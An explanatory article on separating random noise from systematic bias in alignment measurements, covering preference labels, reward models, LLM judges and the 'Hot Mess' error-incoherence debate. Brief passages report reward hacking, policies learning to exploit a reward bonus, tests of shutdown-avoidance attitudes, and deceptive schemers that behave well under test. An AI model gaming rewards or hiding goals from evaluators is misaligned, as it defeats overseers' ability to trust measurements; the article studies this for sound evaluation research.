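# Random noise and systematic bias in AI alignment: telling the two apart and correcting each

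## The two kinds of error and where they enter an alignment pipeline

Random error, or noise, scatters repeated measurements around the right value, while systematic error, or bias, makes them agree on a wrong one. The difference matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because developers steer and check their systems using measurements such as which of two answers a person prefers, what score an answer gets, and how often a model goes along with a harmful request. For example, a language model that marks answers from 0 to 10 might give the same answer 6, 8 and 7 on three tries. This is noise, and averaging a few scores reduces it. Another model might give a long but empty answer 9 every time. This is bias, and averaging doesn't reduce it, however many scores are collected.

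This kind of scatter is easy to produce by raising a judge model's temperature, the setting for how much chance enters its output. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge model score 30 answers five times each at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. Evidence that judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models and found almost no correlation, below 0.011, between a verdict and the difference in length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a larger effect with a different test. Its verbosity test on the better of two answers changed 10 to 19 verdicts per 100 beyond chance in five judges from 2026. The empty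 answer that scored 9 is therefore an illustration, and probably an extreme one.

### What averaging does to each

Both kinds of error are defined relative to a target quantity, which is what the measurement is meant to capture. A judge's score might be meant to estimate how useful an answer is to the person who asked, or what mark a panel of experts would give it, and a 9 could be right for one target and badly wrong for the other. The error is the measurement minus the target's true value, and it has two parts. Random error changes when the measurement is repeated and averages to zero. Systematic error is the average measurement minus the true value, and it remains however many times the measurement is repeated.

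The terms come from metrology, the science of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines random error as the component that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner", and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines systematic error as the mean of infinitely many repeated measurements minus the true value. These definitions depend on what one chooses to repeat and on having a true value. Where nobody can know the true value, JCGM allows a conventional value in its place, which in alignment is usually somebody's judgement.

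Write T for the true value, b for the bias and σ for the standard deviation of a single measurement. The i-th measurement is then

xᵢ = T + b + eᵢ

where eᵢ is its random error. The average of n measurements is T + b + ē, with ē the average of the n random errors, so the average misses the truth by b + ē. Squaring gives b² + 2bē + ē². Now take the expected value. The b² stays as it is, and the middle term drops out because ē is zero on average. For the last term, the variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n errors has variance nσ²; dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. Hence

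mean squared error of the average = b² + σ²/n

Mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true value, and for a single measurement it equals bias squared plus variance. Averaging n measurements with independent errors divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged. If the errors are positively correlated, averaging reduces the variance by less.

If a model gives acceptable answers to 40% of prompts and a judge passes 45% of all its answers, the judge's bias is 0.05. Each verdict is a 0 or a 1, with a standard deviation close to 0.5.

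| Verdicts (n) | b² | σ²/n | Mean squared error | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.2525 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 0.002525 | 99% |

With a single verdict, the bias is small enough to ignore. At a hundred verdicts, the random error and the bias are equal, and beyond that more verdicts reduce the total error very little. At 10,000, the standard error is 0.005, so the average is ten standard errors from the true value, and an error bar computed from the scatter would be too narrow to include it.

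In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models mark student essays, each essay at least three times. One or two calls per essay were enough to get consistent scores from the same judge. But on 977 essays written for Brazil's national school exam, marked out of 1,000, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points. More calls would make each judge's average more precise but would not close this gap. The human marks in that dataset came from practice-essay websites, with no record of who gave them, so it is uncertain which judges are too harsh and which too lenient. The gap still shows bias, because whatever the right average is, at least one judge's average is off by at least about 110 points. The judges' correlations with the human marks, all between 0.47 and 0.56, did not reveal this bias because adding a constant to every score leaves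 a correlation unchanged.

### From a preference label to a safety score

The best-known method of aligning language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) explains that success is hard to define in many tasks and that agents find loopholes in hand-written rewards. Developers therefore learn the reward from human feedback. They start with a model that can already follow instructions.

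An annotator creates a preference label by marking the better of two answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once offered for comparison, so close in content that the choice could easily go the other way on another day. A label that flips like this is random error. Systematic errors are leanings that annotators share, for instance towards longer answers or answers that flatter the reader's opinions, and collecting more labels does not remove them.

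Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high-noise and low-bias, while labels written by AI models are low-noise and high-bias. This is a practitioner's impression, and the same book describes human biases that seem to conflict with "low-bias". Lambert estimates that a human label costs about a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. If the rule holds, AI labels are cheaper to repeat but benefit less from it, because averaging repeated labels reduces noise but not bias.

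**A reward model learns to predict the labels.** It is a language model with an extra output, a single number r for each answer to a prompt. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for each choice. Adding 10 to every reward does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between rewards.

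The formula includes noise by giving people some chance of picking the worse answer, and a higher chance when the two answers are close. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled labels from the formula, so that 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noise-free versions. The scaling law under test kept its shape but fit slightly less well. The paper speculates that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out. This result is encouraging, but it applies only to noise that follows the formula.

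The formula has no term for bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the formula's assumptions that one scalar reward determines preferences and that there are no annotator effects. Suppose every annotator gives a bonus c to any answer in a confident tone. When A is confident and B is not, the chance of choosing A becomes 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A + c − r_B)). Unbiased annotators would choose A just as often if it deserved a reward of r_A + c, so the labels alone cannot separate the two cases, and the bonus becomes part of the learned reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the reward stands for "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using". The reward model also adds random error, because a different sample of comparisons would have led to somewhat different scores.

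**A policy trains on the reward.** The policy is the model in training. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Each update uses a limited batch of answers, so the result depends partly on which answers the policy happens to write. It also depends on the run's random seed, and Lambert advises running several seeds for a final model. The confidence bonus pushes every update in the same direction, and the policy can learn to write answers that receive it. For tasks such as mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, which is a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong.

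**Judge models score the result.** An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same judgments and found flip rates of 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, so lowering the temperature reduced random error but did not eliminate it. The remaining flips probably come from variation in how the provider's servers run the model.

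The order in which a judge sees two answers is a source of systematic error. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, although both scored above 0.95 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts. Newer judges do better on the whole. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the position test changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than chance would in two judges from 2024, but only 1 to 6 more in the five from 2026. Norman and colleagues still found that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was off by 8 points.

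A safety evaluation gives the model a set of requests and measures how often an outcome occurs. The attack success rate, for example, is the share of harmful requests for which the test counts the model as having complied. The model's replies vary by chance from run to run, so the measured rate does too. Ordinary benchmarks give an idea of the size of this variation. Lambert reports standard deviations between repeated runs of 0.16 points on the trivia test PopQA and 1.48 points on the science test GPQA.

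The systematic error may lie in the question given to the judge. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored a study of AI agents working in a team. The study was meant to count falsehoods that agents asserted, but its judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Such reports were more common in one of the conditions being compared, so the mismatch biased the result. Three capable judge models reproduced the error when scored in the same way, so a better judge would not have helped.

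### Two error rates for yes-or-no verdicts

When a judge can only accept or reject an answer, two error rates describe its bias better than one number. The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good answers that it rejects. In a safety test, a harmful reply that the judge passes as safe is a false positive, and it makes the attack success rate look lower than it is.

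If a share p of the answers is good, the judge's expected pass rate is

p × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

The judge in the table could have a false-positive rate of 15% and a false-negative rate of 10%. If 40% of a model's answers are good, the judge passes 45% of its answers (0.36 + 0.09), which gives the table's bias of 0.05. If 60% are good, the two kinds of mistake cancel and it passes 60%. If 90% are good, it passes 82.5%. The same judge overrates the weakest model by 5 percentage points and underrates the strongest by 7.5, and a check of the pass rate on only the middle model would show no error.

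### Reliability and validity

Social scientists distinguish the two kinds of error in terms of reliability and validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this measurement theory to LLM judges. Random errors affect reliability because they make repeated applications of a procedure disagree, while systematic errors concern validity, which is whether scores reflect the concept they stand for. The judge that always gives a 9 is reliable but invalid. Not everyone uses the terms this way, so a "reliable" judge may mean one with little noise or just one that somebody trusts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts validity and resistance to bias as components of reliability, while *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a judge's consistency with itself separately from its agreement with people.

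Validity also requires more than an average bias of zero. A judge that gives every answer a 7 has no noise. If the answers deserve 7 on average, it has no average bias either, because the points it takes from good answers equal the points it adds to bad ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such a judge to a thermometer welded to one reading, and tested how closely real judges resemble it. Seven judge models assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers then edited the claims, and human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it on only 32% of the edits that should have changed it.

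## Why the same error can count as noise or as bias

Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what changes from one measurement to the next. Suppose a team has two judge models, a strict one that marks every answer a point too low and a lenient one that marks every answer a point too high. If the strict judge scores 100 answers, the average is a point too low, and scoring another 100 doesn't help. If the team instead flips a coin for each answer to decide which judge scores it, the errors mostly cancel. The average is typically off by about 0.1 points, which is the standard deviation of a single error (1 point) divided by the square root of 100. The strict judge makes the same error in both cases, but the error is a bias when that judge scores every answer and noise when the judge is picked at random each time.

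The team could also flip the coin once and let the chosen judge score all 100 answers. The error is random before the flip, because it could go either way and would average to zero over many such flips. Once the coin lands, every score has the same error, so the average is off by a full point. Averaging reduces an error only if its cause varies among the measurements being averaged. Many evaluations resemble the single flip, because a developer picks one of several suitable judge models and uses it for everything.

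The order in which a judge reads two answers can also produce either noise or bias. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), judge models compared pairs of answers in both orders, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This effect is a bias in the new model's favour if a test always puts that model's answer first, but it is noise if the test picks the order at random for each pair.

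### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, the book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, describe the same problem in courts. In one study of criminal cases the average sentence was seven years, but the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. They divide such variation into three parts:

- Level noise is the difference between judges' averages. Over the same ten cases, one judge hands down longer sentences than another.
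- Pattern noise is the difference in how judges rank the cases. A generally lenient judge may be hard on repeat offenders, for example.
- Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's view of the same case, which may depend on whether the judge is tired or in a hurry.

A judge's general severity, particular dislikes, and day-to-day variation all count as noise for a court system in which a defendant could come before any of the judges. For a defendant who knows which judge will hear the case, the severity and dislikes are fixed, and only the day-to-day variation is still random. The Los Angeles Review of Books review of *Noise* says that level noise "arises from bias". Each judge has a constant leaning, and level noise is the spread of those leanings across judges.

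LLM judges show the same kinds of variation. The 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient models marking Brazilian essays is level noise for someone choosing among those models, and the verdicts that flipped in *The Coin Flip Judge?* are occasion noise. LLM judges do not always produce the same outputs from the same inputs, as algorithms should according to Sibony and Sunstein, who call them noise-free for that reason. Perfect repeatability would remove only occasion noise, so a team choosing among five perfectly repeatable judges could still get five different sets of scores.

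### What a score should generalize to

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, turns this into a statistical method. A researcher lists the conditions of a measurement that could have been different, called facets, such as the judge model, the wording of its instructions and the run. A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for others that would have served just as well, and fixed if the researcher wants to draw conclusions only about the conditions in the study. The researcher then estimates how much each facet contributes to the variance, and uses the estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be.

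*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated scores. Three judge models each rate 120 requests written by learners of English, with five runs for each of four wordings of the same instructions, for a total of 7,200 ratings. Real differences between the requests account for 67.5% of the variance. Differences in the models' average severity (level noise) account for 4.8%, their disagreement about which requests are better (pattern noise) for 9.5%, and variation between runs (occasion noise, plus anything unexplained) for 6.7%. The rest involves the wording of the instructions.

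The generalizability coefficient summarizes how well the scores separate the requests. It is the variance of the real differences divided by that variance plus the error variance, so 1 is perfect. With one run of each combination of wording and model, averaging leaves an error variance of 0.079, of which the models' disagreement contributes 0.154/3 = 0.051. The real differences have a variance of 1.089. If the models are a random facet, the coefficient is

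1.089 / (1.089 + 0.079) = 0.93

If they are fixed, their shared preferences are what the researcher wants to measure, and the 0.051 moves from the error to the real differences:

(1.089 + 0.051) / (1.089 + 0.079) = 0.98

Both calculations use the same scores. The 0.98 describes how well they capture the judgement of these three models, and the 0.93 describes how well they would match the judgement of capable models in general. The choice of calculation matters more for a single model with a single wording. Its scores agree closely from run to run, at about 0.93 on a standard measure of agreement, but the coefficient is only 0.74 if other models and wordings would have been equally acceptable.

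Researchers disagree about whether to treat LLM judges as random or fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats questions and wordings as random but judge models as fixed, because people usually select a judge on purpose and have no wider population of judges in mind. In Messing's test on 141 replies from a safety benchmark, differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreement about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Messing's error bars include this variance even though the judges are formally fixed. The paper acknowledges that this makes the bars too wide for anyone interested only in that panel. Bars meant to contain the right value 95% of the time do so 99 to 100% of the time. The wider bars still seem safer for a published score, since readers usually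 take it to describe the model being scored rather than one panel's ratings of it.

### One judge and many questions

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, apply the theory to benchmark scores. They treat each score as the sum of the panel's average for the model, an effect of the question, an effect of the particular answer, the judge's offset (how far that judge's average lies above or below the panel's) and a remainder. Suppose a model gives g answers to each of n questions, and M judges, drawn at random from a panel of N, score every answer. The variance of the average score is then

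V_q/n + V_a/(n × g) + V_r/(n × g × M) + (V_s/M) × (N − M)/(N − 1)

- V_q is the variance between questions, some of which are harder for the model than others. More questions reduce this term.
- V_a is the variance between the model's answers to the same question. More questions or more answers reduce it.
- V_r is the variance of the remainder, which includes a judge's chance variation and its reactions to particular answers. More questions, answers or judges reduce it.
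- V_s is the variance of the judges' offsets, or how much they differ in strictness. Only more judges reduce this term.

The last term does not contain n because the same judges score every answer, so averaging over questions leaves their average offset unchanged. For a fixed set of judges, this offset is a constant. It appears in the variance only because the set could have been different. The factor (N − M)/(N − 1) accounts for drawing M judges from a panel of N without repeats. It is 1 for a single judge and 0 for the whole panel, whose offsets sum to zero by definition.

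The test used five models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model wrote ten answers to each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and all five then scored every answer from 1 to 10. For Claude's answers, the estimates were 0.393 for questions, 0.000 for answers, 0.830 for the remainder and 0.427 for judges. The table uses these estimates in the formula for one answer per question, and adds two designs in which the judge changes from question to question.

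| Design | Judge calls | Question and remainder terms | Judge term | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 80 questions | 80 | 0.0153 | 0.4270 | 0.4423 |
| One judge, 160 questions | 160 | 0.0076 | 0.4270 | 0.4346 |
| A randomly drawn judge for each of 80 questions | 80 | 0.0153 | 0.0053 | 0.0206 |
| Five judges taking turns over 80 questions | 80 | 0.0153 | 0 | 0.0153 |
| All five judges on all 80 questions | 400 | 0.0070 | 0 | 0.0070 |

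With one judge and one answer per question, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance for each of the five models. Doubling the number of questions while keeping one judge reduces the variance by less than 2%. Drawing a new judge for each question takes no more judge calls, but it turns the judges' strictness into noise, which averaging over 80 questions reduces to almost nothing. Having the judges take turns, the method *CyclicJudge* is named after, does slightly better because every judge scores the same number of questions and the offsets cancel exactly.

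Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each design ranked the wrong model first, treating the full panel's ranking as correct. With five judge calls per question, a single judge picked the wrong winner in 51% of 5,000 resamples, compared with 20% for judges taking turns. At fifty calls per question, the single judge was still wrong about half the time, but the rate for judges taking turns fell to 0.2%. These error rates are partly due to how close the top three models were, with panel averages of 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions where the models were further apart, a single judge picked the wrong winner about 20% of the time and judges taking turns never did.

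A judge that subtracted one point from every model's score would leave the ranking unchanged. The offsets changed the ranking because they depended on whose answers the judge was scoring. GPT-5.2 and Claude both scored Qwen's answers more than a point below the panel average, while Claude scored GPT-5.2's answers only 0.23 points below it. Strictness also varied with the task. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, so a judge's strictness on one benchmark may be a poor guide to its strictness on another.

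Anand calculates what this kind of favouritism does to a ranking. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the generalizability coefficient for comparing systems rises towards

variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance of judges' leanings for or against particular systems)

and no higher. On questions from MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.600 for a judge drawn from a set of nine and 0.798 for one drawn from the six current models in that set. The other three were a deliberately weak judge, an older one and a duplicate that ran through a different provider. How reliable a single judge appears thus depends on which other judges one would have accepted in its place. The ceiling also depends on the method. When judges compared two answers instead of scoring one at a time it rose to 0.986, so one judge was enough, although the preference for the first answer remained.

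None of these designs removes a bias shared by the whole panel. If all five judges add half a point for long answers, the panel average includes the half point, but each judge's offset from that average stays the same, and so does the judge term. Comparing the judges with each other therefore cannot reveal the bias. It may change the question and answer terms, where it looks like a real difference between the answers. Kishore built a shared bias into the simulated ratings to see which checks would catch it. Agreement between runs was high, and the models' combined scores correlated at 0.88 with those of simulated human raters and had nearly the same average. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of the text. The models gave about 0.23 points more than the humans for each additional standard deviation of length.

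### Errors that training makes permanent

A reward model's error can also start as noise and become a bias. Reward models made by the same recipe score answers somewhat differently, depending on their sample of comparisons and the random settings they start from. Suppose the annotators like bulleted lists more than they should, so reward models made by this recipe overrate answers with lists by 0.2 on average, and one model happens to overrate them by 0.5. A researcher who trains many reward models would find a bias of 0.2 and count the extra 0.3 as scatter around it. But a developer normally keeps just one model. If it is this one, every answer with a list scores 0.5 too high, and for the policy that trains on these scores, all of the 0.5 is bias, including the 0.3 that arose by chance.

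In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) note that textbook discussions of bias and variance usually imagine training a model many times and count the differences between the resulting models as variance. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary its prompts and the randomness in its outputs. An error caused by an unlucky training run is therefore variance in the textbook analysis but bias in theirs.

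The source of an error still affects the remedy. Averaging several reward models reduces the 0.3 that is specific to one of them but leaves the 0.2 they share. Generating more answers with the policy reduces neither. A random error in a preference label likewise becomes permanent once the label is recorded. If an annotator clicks the wrong button, a training run that passes over the dataset three times uses the same wrong label three times.

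This kind of bias can also change over time. Kishore points out that companies update proprietary models without notice, and recommends recording the version and date. If a provider replaces a judge model halfway through a project, the earlier and later scores may contain different biases, which could look like a change in the model being tested.

### Bias and variance in AI behaviour

The same analysis can apply to an AI model's own behaviour, with each answer as a measurement and the correct answer as the true value. Hägele and colleagues used it to ask how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal makes systematic errors. One that behaves erratically makes random errors, and its failures would look more like industrial accidents. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

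error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

where both the top and the bottom are sums over all the questions in a test. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, and a value near 1 means that almost all the error comes from variation between tries.

Hägele and colleagues tried three ways of defining bias and variance for multiple-choice answers and got similar results. The easiest to calculate by hand represents each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the other three. Bias² is the squared distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between the answers and their average.

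| Answers to one question over many tries | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the four options equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Correct 90% of the time, the same wrong option 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

When the model in the last row makes a mistake, it is always the same one, but its error-incoherence is 0.9 because the mistake is rare. A high value can therefore mean either scattered errors or one specific error that occurs only occasionally.

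The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, programming tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about risky attitudes such as a wish to avoid being shut down. The models generally answered each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the example questions in the prompt also changed between attempts, so an error caused by a particular set of examples counted as variance. The same error would be a bias for a user who always sends those examples.

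The clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned for longer and on tasks where it took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had higher error-incoherence at nearly the same accuracy, and the same happened on SWE-bench when they split by number of actions. Instructing models to reason for longer had a smaller effect, slightly lowering error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. Results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

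Error-incoherence requires a target because its formula includes bias, which is undefined without one. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from the questions about risky attitudes, there was no single correct reply. They converted the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and reported only how much these varied. The variation increased with the length of reasoning, but it does not measure what share of the models' failures was systematic.

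Even where a target exists, somebody has to choose it. The paper divides bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. A model that perfectly maximizes a badly designed reward has no bias relative to its training objective but may have a large bias relative to the developers' intentions. Hägele and colleagues believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, most of which had clear right answers. That gap is probably much larger in the open-ended work for which developers use learned rewards.

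### Objections to the Hot Mess study

On the forum LessWrong, RobertM criticized *The Hot Mess of AI* in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objecting that error-incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude from this that it would not pursue harmful goals. A commenter adds that good players of many games randomize on purpose, so their varied moves could count as incoherent however well they play. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that such a low bias would be good news, because any wrong goal would then be inconsistent between copies of the model and over time. He also apologized for parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it to make clear that the measure covers only the share of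 error due to variance. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", but its conference abstract still says "incoherence".

They also disagree about deceptive schemers, models that hide a wrong goal until they can act on it. RobertM thinks the paper assumes there won't be any. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer counts as bias in the framework, since it consistently causes an outcome nobody intended. Scheming does fit that definition of bias, but a schemer that behaves well during the test would show little bias in the results, so low measured bias is weak evidence against scheming.

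RobertM notes that error-incoherence fell with model size for Gemma 3 on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein points out that it rose with intelligence in two of three settings. One was a toy task in which small models imitated a mathematical procedure, and the other was a survey asking people how intelligent and how coherent they considered various animals, organizations and AI systems. This is thin evidence that larger models fail more randomly, and Sohl-Dickstein concludes only that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce error-incoherence.

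The result on long reasoning has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a long argument can make more of a question's options look plausible than a short one can. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Splitting the answers to each question at the median does not rule this out.

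*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that errors which look random may have causes that developers can find. A model may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look up something it needed, or have badly calibrated values for the situation. The post predicts that losing track explains most of the effect of long reasoning. It proposes testing this by repeating the failed tasks with the instruction reinserted just before the decision, but reports no results. If the prediction is right, changing the prompt would remove some of what the Hot Mess paper counts as variance.

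Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. It is therefore unknown whether the finding applies to the much more capable models of late 2026, which often work on a task for hours.

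## How to tell noise from bias: repeats, controlled changes and outside anchors

Researchers can tell noise from bias by controlling what changes between measurements. If they repeat a judgement under identical conditions, any variation in the results is noise. If they change only something that should not matter, such as the order of two answers, and the judgements shift consistently, the judge is biased. They can detect an error that all the judges share only by comparing the judgements with an outside anchor, which is a measure of the target quantity whose errors are independent of the judges' errors.

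### Repeating the same judgement

The simplest way to measure a judge's noise is to send it the same request several times and count how often the verdict changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* did this 50 times for each of 29 pairs of answers, with two judges. Their flip rates averaged 13 to 14% over the pairs, but for the median pair, only 4% of one judge's verdicts and 6% of the other's went against the majority. Most pairs got steady verdicts and a few split almost evenly, so an estimate from a handful of pairs could be far off. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so noise on ordinary pairs is probably lower.

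In the same data, a majority vote of 11 calls matched the majority of all 50 calls 95% of the time. Eleven calls are therefore enough to learn the judge's usual verdict, but that verdict could still be wrong.

Repeats isolate random noise only if the input stays the same and the judge generates a new verdict each time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* shuffled the order of the two answers between calls, so the order may have caused some of the flips. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs with response caching turned off. A cache returns the stored verdict, which would make any judge look perfectly consistent.

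Reward models give the same answer the same score every time, as Wei, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*. Repeated scoring therefore shows no noise, even though the scores still contain every error the model picked up in training.

High consistency can be a symptom of bias, since a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict on every repeat. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the largest position bias in Norman and colleagues' study, was also the most consistent. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found a similar problem in Qwen-2.5-coder as a judge of software tests. Its verdicts were about as consistent as coin flips (50.4%) until the prompt contained a biasing cue. They then became highly consistent, probably because the judge had stopped assessing the code.

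### Swapping the order

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B ten times in each order. A wins 9 of 10 when it comes first and 5 of 10 when it comes second. Within each order the input is identical, so variation between calls is noise. The gap between 90% and 50% is position bias, because only the order differs. Averaging the two orders gives A a 70% win rate and cancels the advantage of coming first, since each answer came first equally often. But if A is the longer answer, it is longer in both orders, so the 70% still includes any bonus for length.

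Noise limits how precisely one can measure the bias. With ten calls per order, the gap has a standard error of about 18 points:

√(0.9 × 0.1/10 + 0.5 × 0.5/10) = 0.18

Even if order had no effect, a gap of 40 points or more in either direction would occur about 14% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, so one pair is weak evidence of an order effect. A hundred similar pairs would reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points.

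Papers also measure position bias in different ways. Norman and colleagues measure how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%. In the example, the first answer wins 14 of 20 calls (nine when A is first and five when B is first), or 70%, so their measure would be 20 points rather than 40.

Another common measure is the share of pairs in which the judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped, because it picks the same position both times. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found rates from 24% to 53% across four judges, with 1,200 pairs each. This rate alone does not separate noise from bias. With one call per order, the judge in the example would change its verdict half the time, and so would one that flipped a coin each time. But only the judge in the example favors a position, picking the first both times in 45% of pairs and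 the second both times in 5%. The coin-flipper does each in 25%.

*BayesJudge* (2026) counted the directions for three judges of summaries:

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs | First answer both times | Second answer both times | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Claude Haiku's inconsistency is mostly a bias towards the second answer. DeepSeek has a weaker bias in the same direction, and more of its inconsistency looks like noise.

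Judging in several orders usually means making more calls, which also reduces noise. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges picked a score from a list, and some favoured certain positions in it. To isolate the effect of order, the study averaged ten judgements whether the list was in one fixed order, random orders or a balanced set of orders. Balanced orders correlated better with human scores than the fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons and were never detectably worse. The gain was clearest for the judges with the strongest position bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

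Telling a judge to ignore the order of the responses does not reliably remove position bias. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project in which eight models together chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. With one style of label, an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than five points.

### Separating random flips from bias in 2024

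In 2024, Wei and colleagues combined repeats with order swaps. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo for each verdict five times and estimated q, the chance that a verdict flips at random. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4o's verdicts flipped about 3% of the time, although studies of position and length bias at the time often assumed that a judge would always give the same verdict.

Randomly flipping a fraction q of verdicts pulls every win rate towards 50% and multiplies the gap between two rates by 1 − 2q. If 10% of verdicts flip, a 40-point position bias looks like 32 points. Wei and colleagues corrected for this and found that the favoured position depended on both the model and the wording of the prompt.

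For length, they compared how often each judge agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer and with people who had chosen the shorter one. All the judges favoured longer answers more than people did. But the answers were ordinary model outputs, so the longer ones may have differed in other ways too.

### Rewriting an answer to change one feature

Researchers can isolate a feature such as length by making two versions of the same answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. They had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrite the result to undo the change.

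The judges compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original. Rewriting can change the style in unintended ways, and with this method both versions have a similar amount of unintended change. The method comes from *RATE* (2024), which found significantly different effects when it used two rewrites instead of one.

Four reward models and three LLM judges assessed 100 pairs for each feature. People also assessed the pairs, with three votes on each. On average, the models preferred the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases. They disagreed with the human majority in about 40% of cases, a disagreement the paper calls miscalibration.

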